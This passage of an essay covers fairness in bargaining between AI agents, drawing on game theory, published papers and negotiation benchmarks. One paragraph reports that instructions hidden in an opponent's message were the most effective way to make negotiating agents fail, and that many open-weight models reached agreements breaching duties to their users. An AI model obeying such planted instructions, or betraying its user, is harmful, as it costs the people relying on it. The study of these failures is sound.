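If B makes the final demand and A's agent accepts with a probability of about two thirds, each firm expects a payoff of about 22. If A makes the final demand and B's agent applies the same kind of rule, B's agent accepts about 60% of the time, and the expected payoffs are 33.3 for A and 13.3 for B. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers its fair share. A would get 33.3 hours, its share under the egalitarian rule, and B would get 44.4, its share under Kalai-Smorodinsky. About 22 hours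 would be left idle, but the firms would avoid the risk of losing all 100. The payoffs would be 33.3 for A and 22.2 for B, at least as good for both firms as the expected payoffs under either random refusal.

Under Armstrong's proposal, a firm neither gains nor loses by exaggerating its own fair share, because its claim affects only what the other firm gets. Another commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* objected that slight spite or noise could then lead an agent to make a harmful claim, and said that a small penalty for unfair claims would prevent this. The idle hours are also a problem, because both firms will want to use them after signing and will have to argue about how to divide them.

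In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of conflict with small trained agents. They call it normative disagreement, which means disagreeing about the principle for choosing among deals that benefit both sides. Purely selfish demands don't count. For example, if one outcome gives the players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, an agent that insists on the second is just being selfish, because no impartial welfare function would rank it higher.

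In one game, the players repeatedly chose between two concerts and got nothing if they chose differently. One concert gave them the higher total payoff, and the other was better for whoever was worse off. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. They could maximize their total by always collecting a shared coin together, but this favoured one of them. A more equal outcome required letting the less favoured player sometimes take a coin alone.

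The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the paired agents usually cooperated. In the concert and coin games, they did somewhat worse even when both agents had learned to maximize the same welfare function, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates until it detects cheating and then punishes. In the coin game, these agents sometimes mistook an opponent's attempt at a more equal outcome for cheating and punished it.

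As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the opponent seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that looks like real cheating. They call such agents norm-adaptive. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no welfare function in common. In the computing cluster example, an agent that accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky or Nash could settle on Nash with one that accepts the egalitarian rule or Nash, and each firm would get 50 hours.

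A flexible agent gives its opponent a reason to be rigid. When an agent that will accept either total welfare or equality as the standard meets one that will accept only equality, they end up with equality. Each principal would therefore like its own agent to accept few standards and the other agent to accept many, but if both accept only a few, they may have none in common. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between exploitability and robustness, and their method doesn't remove it.

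The list limits how little an opponent can make the agent accept. If A's agent accepts only the Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian rules, a truthful opponent can't get it below 33.3 hours. Adding the rescaled sum would make more agreements possible but lower A's worst case to 20 hours. The designer has to choose the list before knowing which party the agent will represent, so a short list of rules that are tolerable for either party seems sensible.

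### Making an impasse less costly

Parties who can't agree on what is fair may still agree on how to reduce the harm if bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative who can demand it or hold back. If both demand it, they fight a war and each country gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

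The countries don't know how their representatives will play, but they can still agree to raise no armies and to instruct the representatives to bargain as if conflicting demands still gave each country −3. If both representatives then demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1. The representatives face the same choices and scores as before, so they should make the same demands. Only the worst outcome changes, and it improves for both countries. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves neither side worse off however the representatives would have played it. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

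The method doesn't determine who should get the desert, and a greedy representative stays as greedy as before. It also assumes that representatives ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the units or starting points of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones, since otherwise one country could raise an army while the other didn't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that people can check afterwards from what the players did, such as a promise not to use a certain action. Such promises may be easier to verify than an agent's internal instructions.

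In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé add a second step to the agents' usual bargaining programs. If the original programs would produce a wasteful outcome, the new ones replace it with one that is better for both sides. Two firms could use this to avoid leaving the whole cluster idle after a failed negotiation.

A guaranteed payoff if talks fail can weaken other defences, though. Suppose two parties dividing 10 units agree that each will get 4 if they fail to reach a deal. If the agent accepts a demand for 7 with probability 0.7, its opponent now expects 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.1 from making that demand, which is more than the fair share of 5. To deter the demand again, the agent must accept it with a probability just below one third. The agent's own average payoff is then about 3.7, compared with 2.1 when both sides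 got nothing if talks failed. The fallback therefore helps a fair agent, but only if the agent refuses more often than before.

The parties can also agree to avoid the damage of an impasse but sell the savings to an outsider, so that an impasse remains just as bad for them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players lose 9 each if neither yields, while every other outcome gives them a combined payoff of 6. They agree in advance that if neither yields, they will switch to one of the better outcomes but still end up with −9 each, and give the difference of 24 to an outsider. Before play begins, the outsider buys the right to this payment. The players keep the money from the sale and have as much reason as before to avoid an impasse.

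Several safe improvements are often possible, and the players may prefer different ones, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make this choice harder.

### Lies about private information

Most of these defences respond to deals that look unfair, so an opponent that can make a greedy demand look fair may never trigger them. In the table, A's agent treats B's statements as true.

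| Defence used by A's agent | B's lie | What A's agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, with any *a* | An hour earns B only 0.25 | Gives B 80 hours, because both firms seem to gain 20 |
| Reciprocity | B's instructions forbid a better offer | Excuses the demand |
| Random refusal, with Nash's rule as the fair deal | B has an alternative worth 20 | Gives B 70 hours without a draw |
| List of rules that includes the egalitarian one | An hour earns B only 0.25 | Gives B 80 hours as an egalitarian deal |

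Safe Pareto improvements don't help here either, because they leave the demands unchanged, including those based on lies. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that their agents knew each other's true rewards, which is unrealistic when principals have reasons to misstate what they want.

A's agent can ask for evidence, such as a written quote for the machines B claims it could rent. It can also define fairness by something both sides can see. If it treats 50 hours each as fair and randomly refuses larger demands, B gains nothing by lying about its profits or alternatives, because the agent ignores both.

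But then the agent also ignores true claims. *Ultimatum Game* cites a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give other agents no incentive to lie about their utilities. The equal-hours agent is inefficient when B's circumstances really are unusual. Suppose B has an alternative worth 28. It can't accept 50 hours, which would earn it only 25, so it asks for 60. A's agent refuses about one time in six, even though the deal would leave both firms better off.

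## Would people choose fair agents for themselves?

Every way of defending a fair agent has a drawback, and a principal who just wants a good result may see no reason to accept it. A fair agent's value also depends on which agents everybody else uses. Choosing an agent is therefore itself a game, which the principals play before negotiation starts.

### The agent-choice game

Suppose principals meet in random pairs and their agents divide 10 units. A fair agent proposes an even split but gives in if the other side insists on more. A selfish agent demands 7. When two selfish agents meet, they fail to agree half the time and otherwise settle for 5 each, so each gets 2.5 on average. The table shows what a principal gets on average.

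| Principal's agent | Against a fair agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 5 | 3 |
| Selfish | 7 | 2.5 |

If nearly everyone has a fair agent, switching to a selfish one raises a principal's payoff from 5 to 7. If nearly everyone has a selfish agent, switching to a fair one raises it from 2.5 to 3. When a share *p* of the agents are selfish, a fair agent averages 5 − 2*p* and a selfish one averages 7 − 4.5*p*, so the two are equal at *p* = 0.8. This mix is stable because selfish agents earn less than fair ones when their share rises above 0.8 and more when it falls below.

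In the stable mix everyone averages 3.4 units, compared with 5 if all the agents were fair. The whole difference comes from pairs that fail to reach a deal. In 64% of pairs both agents are selfish, and half of those pairs reach no deal and lose the 10 units they could have divided.

Now suppose two selfish agents fail only 20% of the time, so each expects 4. A selfish agent then does better whether its opponent is fair (7 instead of 5) or selfish (4 instead of 3). Everyone picks a selfish agent and gets 4, although they would all get 5 with fair agents. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever selfish pairs fail less than 40% of the time.

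Software that is better at closing deals can therefore make people worse off for a while. As the failure rate among selfish pairs falls from 50% to 40%, selfish agents replace the remaining fair ones, and the average payoff drops from 3.4 to 3. It doesn't return to 3.4 until the failure rate falls to 32%.

Both patterns appeared among the contract negotiators that Sunder and colleagues built in 2018. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner outscored the prosocial agents against both selfish and prosocial opponents, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The selfish agent trained with a prosocial partner outscored them only against a prosocial opponent, as in the table above.

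The picture changes if the fair agent accepts a demand for 7 only 70% of the time, so that greed doesn't pay.

| Principal's agent | Against a refusing agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 5 | 2.1 |
| Selfish | 4.9 | 2.5 |

If everyone has a refusing agent, nobody gains by switching, because they would get 4.9 instead of 5. If everyone has a selfish agent, nobody gains by switching to a refusing one either. Which outcome a market reaches depends on its starting mix of agents, and the tipping point is 20% selfish agents. An agent that accepted the demand only half the time would raise the tipping point to 60%, but its principal would get an average of just 1.5 from each selfish opponent.

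This assumes that principals can't go back to the accommodating agent, the fair agent that always gives in. Among refusing agents, the accommodating agent also gets 5 every time, so its principal gets the same protection without ever losing a deal by refusing. Once about 5% of agents are accommodating, demanding 7 becomes profitable again. In a market full of selfish agents, the accommodating agent earns 3, more than either alternative. Such a market would drift back to the mix of 80% selfish and 20% accommodating agents, in which a refusing agent would average only 2.7.

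People may also care about more than their own payoff, like the employees in Anthropic's market who asked for friendly agents. If every principal in the first table valued a unit for the other side at a fifth of a unit for themselves, the stable share of selfish agents would fall from 80% to 53%, and the average payoff would rise to about 4.3. Some principals would still choose selfish agents, because a selfish agent takes two extra units from a fair one and the other principal loses exactly two. Concern for the other side's payoff would make someone pass up that gain only if they cared about a stranger at least as much as about themselves. A person who dislikes coming out ahead, in the way Fehr and Schmidt describe, would pass it up more readily.

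### Choosing an agent whose goals differ from one's own

Even a completely selfish principal may prefer an inequity-averse agent to a selfish one. A selfish agent accepts almost any final offer, whereas an inequity-averse agent known to refuse less than 40% will get 40%.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gave the classic account of why this works. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that they won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if they do. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

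An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagined a company whose board authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The agent can't pay more, and if the seller can see this, the seller gives way. Schelling also pointed out that an agent may have its own incentives. An insurance company's threat to go to court is more believable than a driver's, because the company has to protect its reputation in later claims. A developer whose model bargains for millions of users is in a similar position, since giving in to one opponent would teach others to push just as hard.

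Commitment also works with selfish agents. In the first table, a principal who visibly deploys a selfish agent and can't withdraw it will get 7, because the other side's best reply is a fair agent. Both principals therefore want to move first. Schelling warned that if a buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may sign a binding demand before the other's arrives, making a sale impossible. Principals who deploy selfish agents without knowing the other's choice run the same risk.

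A seller could also get around the buyer's bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party has some reason to agree, because they collect no forfeit if the seller accepts $16,000. A commitment therefore holds only if everyone able to cancel it refuses to, and for an AI agent, the person most likely to give in is usually its own principal.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) formally separates what agents pursue from what principals get by assigning two sets of payoffs to the same actions, one for the agents and one for the principals. It then measures welfare regret, which is the highest welfare the principals could have reached minus the welfare their agents' behaviour gives them. In the machine-time example, if welfare is the sum of profits, the highest possible welfare is 100. A deal at (50, 25) therefore has a regret of 25, and an impasse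 has a regret of 100.

It also defines an ideal welfare, the total if every principal got their favourite outcome at once. For the two firms this would be 100 + 40 = 140. That is 40 more than they can achieve together, and because the gap comes from their conflict over the hours, no choice of agents could close it.

If both sides can see the agents' contracts, delegation can eliminate waste. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the only equilibrium once the players act through agents whose contracts everyone knows. For example, if each principal publicly promises to reward its agent only for meeting a target of at least 5 of the 10 units, an even split is the only deal that rewards both agents.

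But targets of 7 and 3, or 9 and 1, would also use up all 10 units. Visible contracts can prevent an impasse without making the division any fairer, and the principals still have to compete over the targets.

That competition may have a more even outcome than a race would. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargaining in which both sides try to commit, and how much each side loses by backing down depends on the demands they have made. As these losses become very large, the only predicted outcome is Kalai's bargaining solution, which in its standard form gives both sides equal gains. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately in this model, though it also has equilibria with delay.

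Experiments with people support the idea that agents serve as commitments. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent kept participants from changing course halfway through a game in reaction to others' moves. In a simulated population whose members could delegate or act for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run. According to the article, highly unequal results could put people off delegating even where it would help.

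### Which objectives spread

Most principals will copy whichever agents seem to do well rather than work out an equilibrium. Economists model this process with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which each individual's preferences guide its behaviour, but real payoffs determine which preferences become more common. A preference for fairness can spread in such a model if it leads others to act in ways that earn its holder more money.

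Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the stability of an outcome depends largely on whether individuals can see each other's preferences. If they can, a stable outcome must be efficient. Suppose all agents are selfish and average 2.5. A newcomer splits evenly with its own kind and acts selfishly toward everyone else. It gets 5 from its own kind and 2.5 from the others, so its share of the population can only grow.

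If preferences are invisible, the newcomer can't recognize others like itself. A stable outcome then has to be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could raise their real payoff by acting differently. Every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who acted differently would lower their own real payoff, is stable. Universal refusal and universal selfishness are both strict equilibria in the second table, so selection doesn't favour the better of them.

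Fairness based on recognition can survive even if recognition is imperfect. Suppose the newcomers have taken over, and a selfish agent can pass as one of them with probability *e*. It gets 7 when the disguise works and 2.5 when it fails, so it averages more than 5 only if *e* is above five-ninths.

Dekel and colleagues also found that a wasteful equilibrium may collapse even if individuals only occasionally see each other's preferences. If the newcomers recognized each other in just 1% of their meetings, they would average 2.525 with their own kind, slightly more than the selfish agents get. But *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if individuals receive an almost uninformative signal of each other's preferences, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often they receive it. For AI agents, this suggests that a rare but thorough inspection of an agent's objective could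 do more good than constant vague hints about it.

These models usually assume that individuals play an equilibrium given their preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, criticize this as an artificial restriction on the available strategies. The criticism applies especially to software, because a designer can program behaviour directly. An agent could split evenly with opponents that can inspect it and demand 7 from everybody else. Selection may therefore favour agents that are fair to opponents that can inspect them but have no general concern for the other side.

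Fairness can also survive without visible preferences if like tends to meet like. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this case and found that evolution favours a type they call *homo moralis*, which maximizes

(1 − *k*) × (own payoff) + *k* × (own payoff if the other side acted the same way).

A type with *k* = 0 is selfish, and one with *k* = 1 considers only what would happen if everybody did the same. The surviving value of *k* equals the extent to which individuals meet their own type more often than by chance, so pure selfishness survives only when meetings are random. Lu and colleagues used this kind of objective, with *k* = ½, for their moral version of GPT-4o.

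The same force helps the simple fair agent in the first table. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability *s* and a random opponent otherwise. In a population of fair agents, a selfish newcomer averages 7 − 4.5*s*, which is less than the fair agents' average of 5 once *s* exceeds 44%. If selfish pairs fail only 20% of the time, *s* must exceed 67%.

Traders could sort themselves in this way by returning to partners who treated them well, or by joining a platform known for fair dealing. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the evolutionary theory is incomplete without these choices, because preferences determine who deals with whom, and those matches affect which preferences survive. But to choose a fair partner, principals need some evidence of who is fair.

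### Can an agent prove that it is fair?

Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, because a person with a true claim can call in a doctor or show audited accounts. A principal with a fair agent could publish the agent's instructions. This would help less than it might seem, because the other side can't tell whether the principal has deployed an agent with those instructions.

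Even if an agent's instructions are genuine, an opponent who reads them may learn little about how the agent will behave, since asking for aggressive tactics made no clear difference in Anthropic's market. The opponent has to test the agent to find out.

A platform that runs both agents can confirm which model and instructions each side is using, and can stop principals from changing them or stepping in once the talks begin. Anthropic's employees couldn't intervene in their agents' negotiations, much like Schelling's board that can't meet for months. This works only if the principals trust the platform, and a platform that earns a commission on completed deals has little incentive to help agents refuse them.

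An agent can also build a reputation for fairness. The most informative evidence is a record of turning down deals that would have benefited its principal. Moderate offers don't help, because selfish agents make them too. A new agent has no such record, and someone has to bear the losses from building one. A developer could spread these losses over all the users of a model, provided that users can't switch off the model's willingness to refuse such deals.

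A buyer's agent that published all its instructions might reveal that its principal would pay up to $260 for the bicycle. It would do better to disclose how it responds to unequal offers but keep the limit secret. In the earlier examples, an agent that refuses bad deals benefits from being recognized, and so does one that stubbornly demands 7. The accommodating agent does better if nobody recognizes it, because an opponent who does will always ask for more.

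### Equilibria among language models

Researchers can fill in the table of the agent-choice game by experiment. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by having agents negotiate over a set of items that each side valued differently. They tested nine language model variants, hand-written strategies and an approach based on reinforcement learning.

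The researchers used the results to estimate each agent's payoff against every other and to look for equilibrium mixes of agents. They then judged the agents in those equilibria by welfare, envy-freeness and regret (how much a principal could have gained by picking a better agent). They also resampled the data to see how much chance could have affected the estimates.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness, and they were also the hardest to exploit. In this experiment, agents that were good for their own principals were also good for both sides, unlike in the first table, where the selfish agent's extra units come from the fair one. Agents that find mutually beneficial trades have more to divide, so a principal who chooses a model out of self-interest might also benefit the other side.

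A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. If those models were common, principals would have a reason to deploy something like Tough, even if it did badly against copies of itself. Smithline and colleagues also found that models made fewer obvious mistakes when their prompts included more strategic advice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the method could be repeated on new models.

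The link between skill and fairness may not last as models improve. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models and over 5,000 games, in which agents allocated items, negotiated treaties or shared out a public budget. More capable models increased the total gains, but they also took more from weaker opponents. In the study, play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. A gap in ability did less damage in the treaty game than in the other two. Giving models more computing time to reason did not reliably improve their results.

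This matches what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 bargained with Haiku 4.5, and it affects which agent a principal should choose. If the other side upgrades its model, the combined payoff may rise while the principal's own payoff falls. The obvious response is to upgrade too, which restores the balance but leaves both sides paying more.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator, such as a platform or regulator, should influence which agents people choose to deploy. Economists usually design the rules under which agents interact instead.

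In the paper's main example, two parties choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and player 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The payoffs include the cost of the agents.

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap, with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both expensive, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
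| Both cheap, no tool (equilibrium if the tool is banned) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both players would be better off with expensive models and no tool than in equilibrium. But from that position player 1 could get 4.84 by switching to the cheap model, and player 2 could get 5.04 by switching to the cheap model and adding the tool, so neither can rely on the other to stick with the expensive model and no tool.

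In the example, the tool is harmful because it adds 0.24 to the value of the contract but costs 0.91 to run. Player 2 uses it anyway because it also moves about 8% of the contract's value from player 1 to player 2. Banning it raises the players' total payoff to 8.47, the highest of the eight combinations of agents, but lowers player 2's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85. Player 1 gains 0.72 from the ban, so both players would be better off if player 1 paid player 2 between 0.05 and 0.72 to accept it.

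A mediator can also offer money rather than ban anything. Suppose two parties must choose whether their agents will negotiate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If their choices differ, each gets −2. If the mediator promises 8 to a party that chooses language when the other doesn't, language becomes the better choice for each party whatever the other does. Both then choose it, and the mediator never has to pay. Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz proved in 2003 that such promises can secure other equilibria too.

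The same method could support fair agents that refuse greedy demands. In the second table, a refusing agent averages 2.1 against a selfish opponent, while a selfish one averages 2.5. If a platform promised to add 0.5 whenever a refusing agent met a selfish one, refusing would be the better choice against both kinds of agent. Once everyone had switched, the platform would pay nothing. In the first table, universal fairness isn't an equilibrium, so the platform would have to keep paying every fair agent more than 2 in each negotiation, or fine every selfish one by that much. In both cases, it would also need to tell the agents apart.

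If fairness between the parties also matters, the mediator can toss a coin to choose the format and tell both parties the result. Each then expects a payoff of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation on data from real language models. They used *GLEE* (2024), a set of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games that they developed with Eilam Shapira and others. In the bargaining games, Alice makes the first offer and Bob can respond with a counteroffer. When Alice and Bob could choose from 13 models, the only equilibrium was for Alice to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

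| Intervention | Total payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | |
| Only Gemini models allowed, without Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 0.082 | +11% |
| Recommended pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice | 0.095 | +30% |

In the voucher scheme, the platform draws a pair of models at random from a chosen list and recommends one model to each party. It pays a voucher only if both follow the advice. The improvement is about 20% after subtracting the vouchers' average cost of 0.0073.

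These percentages probably make the effect look larger than it was. *GLEE* reports how much each model changes its own side's gain, and Madmon and Tennenholtz note that their payoffs would need adjusting to make them all non-negative. The figures therefore seem to be differences from a baseline, so a percentage change in their total depends on the choice of baseline. The absolute gains are about 0.008 and 0.022.

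The restriction to Gemini models also worked only because it excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the mediator allowed that model too, the game had a second equilibrium in which both sides chose it, and the total payoff there was lower than with no restriction.

There is also no single model that a mediator could recommend to everyone. *GLEE* found no model that achieved both the highest efficiency and the greatest fairness against all the others, and giving both sides the same model neither helped nor hurt on average. In the bargaining games, people playing Bob did much worse than the models, but people playing Alice did significantly better. Some principals might therefore do best without an agent.

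Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets may correct themselves as people learn which agents serve them well, and that interference could discourage innovation or remove useful tools. They accept that some markets don't need a mediator and call for ways to identify those that do. The agent-choice game gives some reason to doubt that learning is enough. In the first table, principals who keep switching to whatever earns more end up at 3.4 and stay there with further experience.

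Another objection is that mediation benefits some people at the expense of others, including outsiders such as the firm that sells a banned tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating such firms as parties to the game and, where appropriate, requiring that an intervention make nobody worse off. Their ban on the price tool would fail that requirement unless player 1 compensated player 2. Limiting the choice to one company's models raises a similar concern, because the company that sells those models may be the platform most able to impose the limit.

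## Should an agent serve only its user, or everyone affected?

A mediator that steers people towards certain agents has to decide whose gains count, and so does the designer of a single agent. One view is that the agent is an advocate and should work only for its user, while another is that it should count everyone the deal affects, including the opponent. Bargaining theory can predict what each kind of agent will do, but it doesn't determine whose interests an agent should serve.

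### The case for an advocate

According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that negotiate for users, someone who delegates the sale of a bicycle hands over the authority to bind them, private information and a stake in the outcome. Suppose the seller's agent in the earlier bicycle sale, where any price from 180 to 260 suits both sides, could get 250 but settles for 220 because that splits the surplus evenly. The seller, who could have told the agent to be generous, loses 30 and will probably never find out.

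The law on people who act for others supports this complaint. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent breaches its duty of loyalty if it puts its own values above its principal's and so deprives the principal of a benefit. The same problem arises if the developer built those values in. The paper concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law.

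But the seller's complaint is mostly about secrecy. A seller who knew that the agent aims for the midpoint, and used it anyway, would have little to object to. In the paper's other example, an operator secretly tells a shopping assistant to prefer certain sellers, even when a lower price is available. That user loses money too, and the operator has a commercial motive. Hidden favours to the platform are therefore probably a more serious threat to loyalty than hidden favours to strangers.

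The argument for a loyal advocate also assumes that the other side has one. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products already on sale, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone for consumers, and 11x.ai, which contacts sales prospects for companies. Strict loyalty helps the weaker party when Pine AI deals with a firm that has its own customer-service department, but it helps the stronger party when 11x.ai contacts a person who may have nobody to represent them.

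Loyalty is also harder to build than it sounds. As the paper points out, developers have mostly trained and tested models to help the person in the conversation, and during a negotiation that person is often the opponent. This may be one reason some models concede so readily. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download, and 48% of the agreements they reached breached a duty to the user. Individual models faithfully completed between 6% and 75% of tasks. Hiding an instruction in the opponent's message was, on average, the most effective way to make agents fail, though 9 of the 17 models were more vulnerable to something else. These figures don't cover the leading commercial models, but they suggest that incompetence is currently a bigger risk to users than excessive fairness.

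### What lawyers and brokers owe

Human representatives serve their clients within limits. In British Columbia, a property agent must follow the client's lawful instructions, keep their secrets, avoid conflicts of interest and tell them everything material, according to Mondaq's *Can I Sue My Real Estate Agent For Negligence In BC?*. The agent owes these duties to the client, but having to follow only lawful instructions also protects other people.

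The same article describes a case in which an agent failed clients without favouring the other side. A couple who had recently moved from the United Kingdom bought a home, and their agent didn't warn them about a 20% tax on foreign buyers. The court held the agent 75% liable, the solicitor 20% and the couple 5%. Loyalty includes knowing things that the client wouldn't think to ask about. If an AI agent made this mistake, a court would similarly have to decide how to divide the blame among the developer, the platform and the user.

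Lawyers owe some honesty to the opponent as well. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client. But under the official comment on the rule, estimates of what something is worth and statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact. So a lawyer could say that the seller won't take less than 220 for the bicycle when the seller would take 180. The honesty rule in Claude's constitution also covers opponents and has no obvious exception for such statements, so an agent that follows it has to be more truthful than these rules require a lawyer to be.

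An honest agent can still keep the seller's lowest acceptable price secret by refusing to discuss it, but only if it refuses every time. Suppose the buyer asks whether the seller would accept 200. If agents truthfully say no when the seller's limit is above 200 and decline to answer otherwise, a buyer who gets no answer can infer that the seller would accept 200.

### Choosing before you know your side

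Harsanyi's way of judging social arrangements, applied to a single market, is to ask how you would want bargaining agents to behave if you didn't know whether you would be the buyer or the seller. In the earlier game with 10 units, two fair agents get 5 each, while two selfish ones average 2.5 each because they often fail to agree. Someone equally likely to be on either side would prefer the fair pair.

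Even if you don't know which side you'll be on, this conclusion follows only if the same choice of agent applies to both sides. If you choose only your own agent and expect it to face a fair one, a selfish agent gets you 7 instead of 5 on either side.

That condition holds when one company's model represents both parties. Suppose the surplus from a bicycle sale is 80, and two copies of the model split it evenly but fail to agree 5% of the time, so each user gains 38 on average. Two copies of a tougher version the company is considering would also split the surplus evenly, but would fail to agree 15% of the time. Against another company's agent, the tougher version would fail just as often, but would get 50 of the 80 when they reach a deal.

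| Opponent's agent | User's average gain, ordinary version | User's average gain, tough version |
|---|---|---|
| The same company's model | 38 | 34 |
| Another company's model | 38 | 42.5 |

When two copies of the model negotiate with each other, every dollar that the tough version wins for a seller comes from a buyer who uses the same product, and the extra failed negotiations help nobody. The tough version therefore makes the company's own users worse off on average if more than about 53% of their opponents also use its model. A company with a large enough market share could adopt a milder model solely to benefit its users as a group.

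If the company had a smaller market share, the tough version would benefit its users, so a designer loyal only to them would choose it. But whenever the tough version met another company's agent, the average gain of the person using that agent would fall from 38 to 25.5. An impartial designer counts that loss and rejects the tough version whatever the company's market share.

The argument supports avoiding impasse much more strongly than it supports any particular split. Someone equally likely to be the buyer or the seller expects to gain 40 whether the parties always get 40 each or the buyer always gets 70 and the seller 10. They would need another reason to prefer the even split, such as a dislike of risk. Frequent traders may not have that reason, because their luck evens out. The average participant in Anthropic's first market bought about as often as they sold, so a tilt towards sellers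 would have roughly cancelled out for them.

A human firm that acted for both buyer and seller would have an obvious conflict of interest, and the impartial design seems to have the same conflict. Even if the company kept each user's secrets, it would still be trading one user's gains against the other's. Its best defence is to be open about this, so that users know what kind of agent they have, just as a divorcing couple knows whether they have hired two lawyers or one mediator.

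### People who never change sides

Many people always bargain from the same side. Suppose a landlord with 200 flats gets an agent that wins an extra $20 a month from each tenant. The landlord gains $48,000 a year and each tenant loses $240, although the average across the two sides of each lease hasn't changed. The tenants are never landlords, so they never get that money back. The same is true of an employer who negotiates hundreds of salaries and a worker who negotiates one every few years.

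The landlord can still ask what they would choose if they might turn out to be anyone in the building. With 200 tenants and one landlord, they would almost certainly be a tenant, and $240 probably matters more to a tenant than to the landlord. But this moral argument gives a landlord who knows their position no selfish reason to follow it, and they can also buy a tougher agent elsewhere.

Even-handedness is risky in an assistant for the general public. The Business Times column *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how Muse, Meta's assistant, offered to lower the columnist's internet bill by phoning the provider and asking for the retention team. An even-handed assistant would also have to consider what price was fair to the provider. If the provider used an agent built only to keep its revenue up, consumers would be the only ones making concessions.

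The column also warns that shoppers and businesses could end up in a costly arms race. The impartial argument still partly holds here, because both sides could save money by agreeing to bargain less hard. But the agreement has to bind the businesses too.

### When the other side has a weaker agent or less money

Paid tiers could give wealthier people more bargaining power. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, for ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and that Meta charges people who exceed Muse's free allowance. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the earlier competition between negotiating prompts, thinks these agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator, but could widen existing gaps if wealthier people get the best ones first.

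A strong agent could avoid exploiting a less skilled opponent by aiming for the deal that two equally skilled agents would reach, which is close to what Nash meant by a fair bargain. The user might object that they paid for a better negotiator. But they would give up only what the agent could have taken from the other side through greater skill, and they would still benefit from an agent that understood them well, found more trading partners and rarely lost a worthwhile deal.

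Weak opponents are hard to recognize. An opponent that accepts a low price may be a poor bargainer, or its principal may be keen to sell. And if strong agents give weaker ones better terms, any agent has an incentive to appear weak.

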